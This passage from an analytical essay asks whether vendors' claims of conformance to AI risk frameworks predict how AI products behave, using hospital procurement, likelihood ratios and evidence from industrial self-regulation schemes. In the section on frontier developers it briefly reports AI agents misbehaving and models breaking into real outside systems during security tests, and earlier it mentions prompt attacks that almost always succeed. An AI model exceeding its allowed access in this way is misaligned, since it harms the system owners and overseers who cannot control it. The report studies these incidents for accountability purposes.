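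Even taken at face value, this conclusion means only that such a prompt exists. It gives no way to find one and no estimate of how often attackers would succeed. The theorem is consistent with a system that fails against one attack in a billion and with one that fails against every second attack. It also has no bearing on how common ordinary mistakes are, such as the six severe errors in the hospital's sample, which came from doctors and patients talking normally.

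The theorem alone also can't show that every set of guardrails lets something through. The unprovable statement in Vassilev's proof concerns the length of the shortest program that could output a given prompt, not whether the prompt gets past the guardrails. The theorem applies even to a filter that blocks every prompt, which would be useless but would let no forbidden request through. Better evidence comes from recent tests Vassilev cites, in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

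The proof doesn't establish that continuous monitoring works, either. Vassilev writes that adding newly discovered attacks to the rules "may be effective", and NIST acknowledges in its announcement that his approach "will not completely solve the problem". He recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. This is sensible advice, but a vendor would have to measure whether following it makes its product safer, for example by running the same kinds of attack before and after each update. A vendor that promises immunity to such attacks is promising too much, but the proof doesn't explain why guardrails would fail half the time.

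## Whether conformance predicts how AI systems behave

A hospital can't run a 3,000-draft test on every product it might buy. If vendors that follow a risk framework tended to sell better products, the hospital could use claims of conformance to decide which products to test. Hardly anyone has collected the data that would show whether these vendors' products are better.

### What it means for a claim to predict

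A claim that an AI system conforms to a risk framework predicts safety if safe systems are more likely to have it than unsafe ones. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the share of safe systems with the claim divided by the share of unsafe systems with it. If the ratio is 1, the claim shouldn't change a buyer's estimate of how likely the system is to be safe.

Suppose a hospital is considering 100 tools that draft clinical notes. Half of them are safe, meaning they make a severe error in fewer than 1 draft in 200, but the hospital doesn't know which half. 90 per cent of the safe tools and 80 per cent of the unsafe ones come with a framework claim. (All these figures are invented.) Then 45 safe tools and 40 unsafe ones have the claim, so a tool with the claim has a 53 per cent chance (45 in 85) of being safe, compared with 50 per cent for a tool picked at random from all 100.

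A test can do much better. If 90 per cent of 50 safe tools pass it and only 20 per cent of 50 unsafe ones do, then 45 safe tools and 10 unsafe ones pass, so a tool that passes has an 82 per cent chance of being safe.

For other starting beliefs, the hospital can multiply its odds by the likelihood ratio. The table starts from even odds.

| What the hospital learns | Share of safe tools | Share of unsafe tools | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the tool is safe |
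|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a framework claim | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| It has no framework claim | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| It passes the test | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| It fails the test | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 11% |

In this example, a missing claim is more informative than a claim. This somewhat supports using claims to rule suppliers out, although a third of the tools the hospital ruled out would be safe. Once a tool has passed the test, the claim adds very little. If claims and test results are independent among safe tools and among unsafe ones, a tool that has a claim and passes the test has about an 84 per cent chance of being safe.

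The ratio can also change. If hospitals start refusing vendors without a claim, vendors of unsafe tools will want one too, and a self-declaration is easy to make. Once 90 per cent of them have a claim, the ratio is 1. A claim stays informative only if it is harder to get for an unsafe tool than for a safe one.

A claim of conformance could predict how a system behaves even if the framework has no effect on that behaviour. Well-run companies might both adopt frameworks and write better software, in which case a buyer could use the claim as a sign of a well-run company. A legislator deciding whether to reward conformance also needs to know whether adopting the framework improves a company's products.

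### What NIST planned to find out

In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST said it planned evaluations, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems". It intended to develop metrics and methods with others and share the results broadly. In a roadmap published with the framework, NIST listed measuring effectiveness fifth among ten priorities and noted that its involvement in the work would depend partly on resources.

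As of early December 2026, NIST appears not to have published any result on whether conformance to its AI Risk Management Framework predicts how AI systems behave. In June, NIST's main page on the framework linked to a playbook, crosswalks and examples of use, but not to any evaluation. NIST had expected lessons from users to contribute to later versions of the framework. It is now revising version 1.0, but appears not to have published any of those lessons.

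The 2023 text lists nine benefits that users should expect, including better awareness of risks, clearer procedures for deciding whether to deploy a system, and more capacity for testing. Some of these could well lead to better products, since a company with a clear procedure for rejecting tools is more likely to hold back a bad one. But the list doesn't include a lower rate of errors or harm, so an evaluation of only these benefits could find all nine at a company whose note-drafting tool was as unreliable as before.

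### The nearest study

No published study appears to have compared vendors' framework scores or certificates with independent test results or incident rates. The closest, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), analyses only incidents. It narrowed 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. It used automated keyword searches to look for signs that the organisations involved had done what the AI RMF, the EU's AI Act and European data protection law call for once a system is in use.

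Of the 480 incidents, 57.5 per cent showed some kind of recall, suspension or removal, usually after the harm had happened and under outside pressure. Only 9.4 per cent showed signs of continuous monitoring. Organisations discovered just 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Of those 24, 95.8 per cent showed high or moderate alignment with the AI RMF, compared with 58.1 per cent of the incidents that journalists, users and other outsiders brought to light.

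Every case in the study is an incident, so the last comparison doesn't show that following the framework works, though a vendor could quote it as evidence. To learn whether monitoring prevents incidents, one would also need to know how common monitoring is among systems that never had one. If that figure were also 9.4 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 1. The study includes no incident-free systems, and it doesn't record whether any of the organisations claimed to follow the AI RMF.

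The coding is also unreliable, because a keyword search finds only what reporters chose to mention, and a company may have monitored its system carefully without telling the press. Mumtaz and colleagues recognise this and keep a separate category for insufficient evidence. They also treat MANAGE 3 as covering communication, though in NIST's Core it covers third-party risks.

Their most striking result is partly circular. They rated 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3 per cent of the others. But they judged compliance partly by how the organisation had detected the incident, so the two groups were bound to differ. All the incidents also happened before the rule applied to anyone.

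Organisations that find their own failures probably handle them better, but they may simply be more capable, and many failures that a company finds and fixes quietly never reach a public database. The study draws part of this conclusion itself.

### Language models in the roles of managers

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, examined an earlier step, whether people who apply the AI RMF to a problem would come up with anything likely to reduce risk. They simulated these people by giving the language model GPT-5.5 the text of the framework and telling it to respond as someone at a consumer lender.

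The study varied the model's role, the type of AI system, and the problem that arose. The model played a top executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, or the owner of the AI system. The system was either a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applicants or an assistant, built on a language model, that helps underwriters. The problem was a borderline rejection with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or a drift in how staff used the system, including too much reliance on it. The study collected five responses for each of the 24 combinations, and a language model scored all 120 against a rubric.

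All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into work the role could do, and identifying who was responsible for what. The scorer rated 57 as creating governance value, meaning they would improve the organisation's ability to notice problems, make decisions and correct mistakes. It rated only 22 as plausibly reducing the likelihood or impact of harm.

| Responses that the scorer judged to… | Scoring model (of 60) | Language-model assistant (of 60) |
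|---|---|---|
| apply the framework to a system it fully fits | 60 | 33 |
| create governance value | 27 | 30 |
| plausibly reduce risk | 17 | 5 |

The gap in the last row matters to the hospital because its note-drafting tool resembles the assistant. A manager can adjust the thresholds and error rates of a model that scores applicants, but much of an assistant's risk depends on how people use it, such as whether an underwriter still reads the file or a doctor still reads the draft. On the problem of drifting use, 16 of the 20 responses about the assistant got full marks for how well the framework fitted the system, but none got full marks for reducing risk.

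Role made an even bigger difference to governance value. All 30 responses from the top executive created it, as did 18 from the business-line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the system's owner. This is partly because the rubric gave full credit only if a response connected the work to someone with the authority to act, which an executive already has. Simons and Broniatowski warn against concluding that the executives reasoned better, and argue that the people closest to a system often see a problem but lack the power to fix it.

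Language models wrote and scored all the responses, so the study tests reasoning about the framework, not how organisations behave. No lender changed a system, and nobody measured error rates before and after such a change. The 120 responses are repeated samples from one model, so they don't represent 120 companies. The simulated managers also had an unusually clear understanding of who could decide what, which real staff often lack. Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge these limits and want to repeat the exercise with people.

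Still, the result gives a plausible reason why the likelihood ratio might be low. Every response turned the framework into sensible-looking work, but fewer than one in five led to a plausible reduction in risk. If companies respond similarly, claims based on such work would be common among companies whose systems had not become safer.

### Does documentation make systems safer?

Most framework claims rest on documents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say in *Unsafe at any AUC* that, despite many competing standards for documenting data and models, few researchers have examined whether the documents improve people's knowledge of risks in a way that makes systems safer.

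Kroll and colleagues think documentation can be useful. Investigators need records to work out how a system reached a dangerous state, and writing things down can help a team think. In their view, documentation works when people use it to make decisions about requirements, testing and deployment. When staff write the documents after those decisions to satisfy a requirement, they can become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase quoted from earlier work on auditing. A pile of irrelevant or wrong documents may be worse than none, because it hides the ones that matter.

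A careful process can still produce a bad result. In one example, a model that selected high-risk patients for extra care used the cost of each patient's past treatment as a measure of medical need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on health care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. An assessor who read the developers' files might have been reassured, but comparing Black and white patients with the same conditions would have revealed the problem.

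Kroll and colleagues are nearly as sceptical about performance scores. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system of software, staff, incentives and procedures, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. For example, a low error rate in drafts would not protect patients if doctors stopped reading them and the remaining errors went straight into the records. This is a good reason to test a product in the setting where people will use it, but not much of a reason to rely on documents instead.

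### Epic's sepsis model

The AUC in that title stands for "area under the curve", a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. For a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Epic, a large US vendor of hospital record software, sold a sepsis prediction model and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan researchers then tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). At the alert setting they examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis.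 Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to the hospital first. The health news site STAT reported that Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore apply to an old version. They also provide no evidence about the AI RMF, which NIST had not yet released.

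But they do show how far a vendor's figure can fall at a new site, and so why the 82 per cent in the invented example depends on who runs the test and where. If the vendor tests its own tool on familiar data, and 60 per cent of unsafe tools pass instead of 20 per cent, the likelihood ratio drops from 4.5 to 1.5. A pass then raises the hospital's belief that the tool is safe from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent.

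### Frontier developers and their incidents

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models write their own frameworks, which describe how they will test their models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

Many of these frameworks are more specific than the AI RMF because they contain "if-then" commitments. For example, a company may commit to tightening security and restricting access if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. These commitments seem to have affected what companies do. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their thresholds, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. This does not show whether the safeguards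 reduced the risk.

Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of the frameworks uncertain. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies comply, partly because most of the frameworks are new and little information is public. There are no standardised external audits, though evaluators embedded in some of the companies may eventually provide better evidence. The frameworks also differ in what they cover, and they rarely set the kind of numerical risk limit used in aviation and nuclear power. Several analyses have questioned whether the frameworks are clear and their thresholds robust. One study found that the companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments much better than others. These assessments examine the promises or whether companies kept them, and none relates a framework's score to how the company's models behave.

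Outsiders cannot read the commitments in one government framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it.

Companies with published frameworks have had incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

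The incidents show that frameworks do not prevent all such behaviour, and a good incident report can show that a particular safeguard failed. Neither shows whether companies have more or fewer incidents with frameworks than they would without them. Nearly every leading developer has a framework, so there is no good comparison group. Twelve companies are also too few for a statistical comparison. With a sample that small, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a link between framework quality and incidents only if the correlation was at least about 0.73, which would be very strong.

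Disclosure is the other problem. Raw counts of incidents mix together how willing people are to report them, how widely people use the system, and how often it causes harm per use, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out. Here is an invented example with two companies:

| | Company with a framework | Company without one |
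|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 10 million | 1 million |
| Harmful incidents per million uses | 1 | 5 |
| Incidents per year | 10 | 5 |
| Share that becomes public | 90% | 20% |
| Public incidents | 9 | 1 |

The company with the framework has nine times as many public incidents, even though its product is five times safer per use. A company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. Public incident counts can also make a framework look more effective than it is, if companies that have one are also better at keeping incidents quiet.

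Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating trends in harm and in use separately, and labelling a problem unclassifiable when the data are too poor, as they often are at present. The main public databases depend on voluntary reports and use different definitions, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025). In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on incident management with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

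### Designing the missing study

Since incident counts are hard to interpret, a study of whether conformance predicts behaviour should measure the behaviour directly. Researchers would choose one kind of product, such as tools that draft clinical notes, and give every vendor's tool the same recordings. The vendors must not see the recordings in advance, and the reviewers who count the severe errors must not know which tool wrote which draft. NIST's testing programme with secret data already works partly like this, but it tests models rather than the finished products that hospitals buy.

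A separate group of assessors would score how well each vendor follows the framework before anyone runs the tests, because knowing the results might make them more generous to a vendor whose tool had done well. The researchers would have to write their own scoring criteria, perhaps giving each of the 72 subcategories 0, 1 or 2 points, and check that two assessors reach similar totals. They should also score the items under MEASURE separately, which could show, for instance, that good testing practices predict a low error rate but written policies don't.

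The researchers would need to record each company's size and the language model its tool runs on. Large companies can afford both a compliance team and better engineers, which could produce a correlation between conformance and behaviour that has nothing to do with the framework. Two tools built on the same model will share many of its strengths and mistakes. But adjusting for the model can hide a real effect if following the framework led a vendor to choose a better model. The researchers should therefore report the result with and without the adjustment. A buyer who knows only that a vendor claims conformance needs the unadjusted figure.

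The number of vendors depends on the strength of the correlation, *r*, that the study should be able to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the standard approximation is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh *r*)² + 3

For a correlation of 0.3, arctanh *r* is about 0.31 and *n* is about 85. The last column below restates each correlation as something a buyer might care about, assuming both scores follow a bell curve.

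| Correlation between framework score and test result | Vendors needed | Chance that a vendor with an above-average framework score has an above-average product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 783 | 53% |
| 0.2 | about 194 | 56% |
| 0.3 | about 85 | 60% |
| 0.5 | about 29 | 67% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 would help a hospital only moderately, because a product chosen at random already has a 50 per cent chance of being above average.

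In practice 85 vendors would probably be too few, because the test results are uncertain. Suppose each tool drafts 3,000 notes, and the true rate across tools averages 6 severe errors per 3,000 notes, with a standard deviation of 3. Chance adds a variance of about 6 to the true variance of 9, so only 60 per cent of the variation in the results reflects real differences between tools. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as about 0.23, and the study would need more than 140 vendors. Errors in the framework scores would raise that number further.

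Reviewing 3,000 drafts from each of 85 tools, at three minutes a draft, would take 12,750 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. Some markets don't have 85 vendors, so the researchers might have to include several kinds of product and compare each tool only with others of its kind. Vendors that expect to do badly would decline to take part if they could, which would leave mostly good products in the sample and probably make the correlation look weaker than it is.

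To find out whether the framework improves products, the researchers would also need to follow vendors over time. They could test the products of vendors that had not yet adopted it, help a randomly chosen half of those vendors adopt it, and test all the vendors' products again a year later. This would take longer, but company size or talent would be unlikely to explain a difference between the two halves.

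The simpler study would be informative even if it found no correlation. With 85 vendors, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation would then run from about −0.21 to 0.21. Even at the top of that range, a vendor with an above-average framework score would have only a 57 per cent chance of selling an above-average product. A hospital could then reasonably stop giving points for framework scores and spend the time on testing.

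## What older standards and accreditation schemes achieved

Researchers have compared chemical plants, factories and hospitals that joined a scheme or earned a certificate with others that did not, looking at outcomes such as pollution, legal violations and patient deaths. In the 1990s, members of the chemical industry's best-known scheme cut their pollution no faster than other firms. Factories certified to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, did better than uncertified ones in several studies but not in all. Nobody appears to have run a similar study on AI.

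### Selection, treatment and decoupling

If certified factories pollute less than uncertified ones, cleaner factories may have been more likely to apply (selection), or the standard may have changed how the factories operate (a treatment effect).

If certified factories pollute as much as uncertified ones, one possible reason is decoupling, in which an organisation changes its documents but not its practice. A factory might write a procedure for checking its valves every week, show it to the auditor, and keep checking them twice a year.

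Researchers can separate selection from treatment if they have measurements from before and after certification. A gap that existed beforehand must be selection, while one that opens afterwards may be treatment. Decoupling is harder to identify because pollution also stays the same when a factory faithfully follows a standard that requires the wrong things, so somebody has to find out what the staff do.

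### Responsible Care before and after 1990

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, when the industry's reputation was still damaged by the Bhopal disaster, a gas leak that killed thousands of people in India. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Like the AI RMF, the codes described what a company should do but let it set its own targets. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company could have met it with a very small reduction. Members assessed themselves each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

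King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants above a certain size must report emissions whether or not they belong to a scheme. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and sector.

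Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the scheme, perhaps because they had more to gain from its good reputation. The correlation was weak, but a buyer who used membership to look for cleaner firms would have done slightly worse than by choosing at random.

King and Lenox looked for a treatment effect by comparing how fast firms reduced their emissions before and after the scheme began. The table restates their firm-level estimates in percentage points a year, adjusted for differences such as size and sector. Non-members in the first period are the baseline, set at zero, and "members" in that period are firms that already belonged to the association.

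| | 1987–1989 | 1990–1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members | 0 | +10.8 | +10.8 |
| Members | −1.9 | −0.2 | +1.7 |
| Members minus non-members | −1.9 | −11.0 | −9.1 |

The figure in the bottom right-hand corner is a difference in differences. Comparing members with their own past removes lasting differences between the two groups, such as better engineers. Subtracting the change among non-members then removes the effects of anything that touched the whole industry, such as a new law. Members' yearly improvement fell behind that of non-members by 9.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 17.

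Without the second subtraction, the scheme could have looked like a success. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over these years, so a typical member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction since joining.

The result doesn't prove that Responsible Care made its members worse. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members, who then cut their pollution. In that case the scheme did some good, but members look worse by comparison. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. In another analysis, which relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the scheme didn't help its members than that it harmed them. But in later estimates from 3,278 plants, which used a different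 method to deal with selection, plants whose owners belonged to the scheme released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants.

### Adding outside auditors

King and Lenox thought that such a scheme might need informed outsiders who could check members and punish those that fell short. The association later adopted the first part, checks by outsiders. From 2005 it required independent auditors to certify each member's management system, with the first audits due by the end of 2007. It modelled the certification on ISO 14001 and required members to renew it every three years.

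Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare, though, so a study of this size could miss a modest benefit.

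One likely reason for these results is that auditors certified companies for having a system to set and pursue environmental goals, under a standard that required no particular level of emissions. The scheme also had less to add by then, because laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to an earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). The auditors may also have been lenient. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that auditors can be lenient with the firms that pay them.

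### The better record of ISO 14001

The evidence for ISO 14001 is more encouraging. The standard requires a facility to review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems. Setting up this system and getting an outside audit cost roughly $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility in the early years, so a certificate took far more effort than a self-declaration.

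Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean air laws, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a facility as breaking those laws, and estimated that certification reduced time in violation by about 25 days a year. The benefit was somewhat larger in the full sample than among facilities that had never broken the rules, which suggests that the standard helped most at facilities with past violations.

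That estimate depends heavily on their statistical model. Potoski and Prakash report that certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and uncertified ones 12.5 per cent, a gap of about four days a year. Even this small gap is doubtful, because their summary statistics give an average of 11.4 per cent for all 3,709 facilities. Since 96 per cent of these were uncertified, the uncertified average should be almost the same. The numbers would fit if the article had swapped the two groups' figures, which would mean that certified facilities were out of compliance slightly more often.

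The rest of the 25 days comes from the correction for selection. Facilities with patchy compliance records were the most likely to seek a certificate, and the model implies that the certified ones would otherwise have been out of compliance about a fifth of the time. That estimate is plausible but hard to check. The model relies partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its legal record only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash got similar results without that assumption, but those results depended more on the assumed shape of the statistical distribution.

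Other work supports a real benefit from certification. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared emissions from more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced theirs more than uncertified ones. In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Toffel studied thousands of US factories and found that cleaner ones were more likely to adopt ISO 14001 and that adopters improved further afterwards. On this evidence, a buyer could have used the certificate as a sign of a clean factory, and a regulator could have had some reason to encourage it. But Toffel's results varied substantially with the choice of comparison group and performance measure.

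A less favourable Swedish study, *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance*, compared 66 manufacturers that had an environmental management system with 50 that had none, over 12 years and in six environmental areas. It accounted for improvements firms had made before adopting the standard. It found no statistically significant difference in how fast the two groups improved, though certified firms may have done better on energy and waste and worse on air emissions. With only 116 firms, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

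Decoupling may explain some of this disagreement. When researchers accounted for how well certified facilities had implemented ISO 14001, thorough implementers performed better than uncertified facilities, but poor implementers and the certified group as a whole did not. An average effect of zero can therefore hide a benefit at some facilities. Buyers can't identify those facilities from their certificates, because thorough and poor implementers hold the same one.

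### Quality management and hospitals

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster in both sales and employment. These are substantial benefits for owners and workers. But the study did not measure whether the companies' products had fewer defects, and a certificate can raise sales simply because large customers insist on it.

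Most US hospitals choose accreditation by an independent body such as the Joint Commission, while others rely on inspections by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared the two groups using the records of older patients. Accreditation was not associated with lower mortality and was associated with only slightly fewer readmissions for common medical conditions.

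Inspectors visited both groups, so the study can't show what would happen in uninspected hospitals. It suggests that patients gain little when a hospital chooses an accreditor over state inspectors. The Joint Commission's new certificate for responsible use of AI may work better or worse than its general accreditation, but hospitals have no reason to assume from the general record that the certificate will make patients safer.

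### When certificates tracked outcomes

Outside audits may be necessary for a scheme to work, but they don't seem to be enough. Potoski and Prakash, like Toffel, thought audits might explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, but when Responsible Care added them, its members' emissions showed no discernible response.

A power to punish may be the missing part. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice showed its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

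| Scheme | Who checks members | What happens to a member that falls short | Did the scheme improve results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The members themselves | It could be expelled, but none had been | Not among members |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Independent auditors | It fails to get or keep a certificate | No discernible effect from adding auditors |
| ISO 14001 in the United States | Usually independent auditors | It may lose the certificate, and regulators can act if it breaks the law | Yes in several studies, though estimates vary |
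| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The industry's own institute | The government can shut it down | Yes in Rees's judgment, but with no comparison group |

The nuclear case is persuasive but hard to generalise because there were few operators, regulation limited competition between them, and all belonged to the institute. King later listed similar conditions in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. He wrote that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and assess compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties.

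ISO 14001 also operated alongside government regulation. Government inspectors visited the average facility in Potoski and Prakash's sample about once a year and could take action against violations. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would still work if regulation were weaker.

Vidovic and colleagues cite evidence that early adopters of ISO 14001 had lower emissions, and that emissions fell the longer a facility operated under the standard. The decline over time is consistent with staff gradually learning to use the system. The early adopters' lower emissions may partly reflect selection, since cleaner facilities may have been more likely to adopt the standard early.

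### What carries over to AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest AI equivalent of ISO 14001, since both are certifiable management-system standards that set no limits on outcomes. The favourable ISO 14001 studies are therefore the best reason to expect certified AI vendors to have somewhat better products. A claim of alignment with the AI RMF is more like early Responsible Care, since companies choose their own targets and usually judge their own progress.

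Whether the benefit carries over to AI depends on why the product fails. Potoski and Prakash suggest that factories break pollution rules out of either ignorance or deliberate evasion, and that a management system helps with the first while outside audits discourage the second. An AI vendor might also be ignorant of a problem, such as an update that makes its note-drafting tool drop allergies from the notes. Requiring staff to rerun the tests after every update would catch this. But some errors persist because nobody knows how to remove them. A factory can often buy a scrubber to clean its exhaust gases, while a vendor may know that its language model sometimes invents a symptom and have no reliable way to stop it. A management system would at best help the vendor limit the damage or withdraw the product.

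AI also lacks the data that made the pollution studies possible. Chemical plants reported their own emissions, but the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals every year, and the inventory covered more than 95 per cent of the industry's production. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. To repeat it for note-drafting tools, researchers would need hospitals to count severe errors the same way for every vendor, certified or not, and to record how many notes each tool drafted. The public databases of AI incidents fall far short of this.

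Without such data, decoupling is easier and less likely to be discovered. Anyone who looked up a chemical company's emissions could discover that it had improved only its paperwork. If an AI vendor does the same, each customer will probably see only a small share of the product's mistakes. A hospital that notices six severe errors may not know whether other hospitals have noticed any.

AI tools can also change faster than industrial plants. A plant's emissions often stay flat for years and then drop when the company installs new equipment, so what an auditor learns in March is probably still true in December. Suppose the vendor of the note-drafting tool replaces the underlying language model every four months. A three-year certificate would then span nine models, and an auditor who visited once a year would see only three or four of them in use. If the vendor's procedures stayed the same,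 the certificate would remain valid even as the rate of severe errors changed with each new model.

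## Procurement that asks for results

An organisation buying an AI tool usually sends vendors a questionnaire, issues a request for proposals, tries one or two products, formally accepts one, monitors it in use and eventually decides whether to renew the contract. Nobody runs the tool until the trial. Before then, the buyer asks how the vendor manages risk, and often moves on to the price once the vendor claims to follow a framework such as the AI RMF. The trial may then show only that staff like the tool, and the acceptance test may show only that it connects to the buyer's other software. If the request for proposals set no limit on errors, a vendor that has already won the contract has little reason to add one.

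The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written by people from US hospitals, insurers and medical technology companies, includes a template questionnaire with more than 90 questions. One asks which AI security standards or frameworks the vendor follows, and gives the AI RMF as an example. Akka could answer by attaching its own declaration. Another asks how the vendor trained, tested and validated its model, and requests performance metrics. A buyer who has time to follow up on only one answer should choose the one about testing.

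### The claim rewritten as contract terms

Suppose the vendor of the note-drafting tool writes in its proposal that it is "aligned with the NIST AI RMF". The hospital could ask to replace that sentence with these terms:

| Term | What the contract says |
|---|---|
| Property | Severe errors in unedited drafts, meaning statements or omissions that could seriously harm the patient if a doctor signed the draft unchanged |
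| Limit | The upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the error rate is below 0.5 per cent |
| Sample | 3,000 drafts from real consultations, drawn at random across all clinics and shifts, with no more than 10 from any one doctor |
| Graders | Two clinicians chosen by the hospital compare every draft with the recording, and a third settles disagreements |
| Version | The software release, language model, settings and instructions listed in an annex |
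| Updates | The vendor gives 30 days' notice and access to the new version, and the hospital repeats the test before doctors use it |
| Logs | The hospital can retrieve every draft, the note the doctor signed and the version that produced the draft |
| Incidents | The vendor reports any severe error it learns of within 24 hours, including errors at other customers |
| Remedy | The hospital pays nothing until the tool passes. If an update fails, the vendor restores the last version that passed, or the hospital can leave without penalty |

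The limit applies to the upper end of the interval so that a vendor can't pass with a small, lucky sample. With 3,000 drafts, the tool passes if the graders find seven or fewer severe errors. In the earlier trial they found six, which gave an interval of 0.07 to 0.44 per cent, so the tool would pass with the same result in the acceptance test.

The tool passes only narrowly, so the details of the sample and the grading matter. If 20 doctors had supplied 150 drafts each and errors had clustered as in the earlier example, the upper end would be about 0.65 per cent and the tool would fail. The limit of 10 drafts per doctor mostly prevents this. If a single grader caught 80 per cent of severe errors, correcting for the missed ones would raise the upper end to about 0.54 per cent, which is also too high to pass. Two such graders would together catch 96 per cent if their misses were unrelated,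 and the corrected upper end would be about 0.45 per cent.

The result for consultations held through an interpreter is undecided. The 300 drafts from these consultations contained no severe errors, but the interval runs up to 1.2 per cent, and 300 drafts are too few for even a perfect tool to meet the limit. Meeting it takes 736 drafts without a severe error, so the hospital has to review another 436, and more if a severe error turns up. It should draw these directly from interpreted consultations, because a random sample of all consultations would need about 4,360 drafts to include that many. The contract should also state what doctors do in the meantime, such as writing these notes themselves or having a second person check each draft against the recording.

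The vendor could fairly object that the test is too likely to fail a good tool. If the true rate of severe errors is 0.2 per cent, the tool has about a 26 per cent chance of making eight or more in 3,000 drafts and failing. With 6,000 drafts, the tool could make up to 19 severe errors and pass, and the chance of wrongly failing it would drop to about 2 per cent. A confident vendor might offer to pay for the larger test. Both sides need to agree on the size beforehand, because a vendor that could keep extending the test until the count looked good would pass more often than it should.

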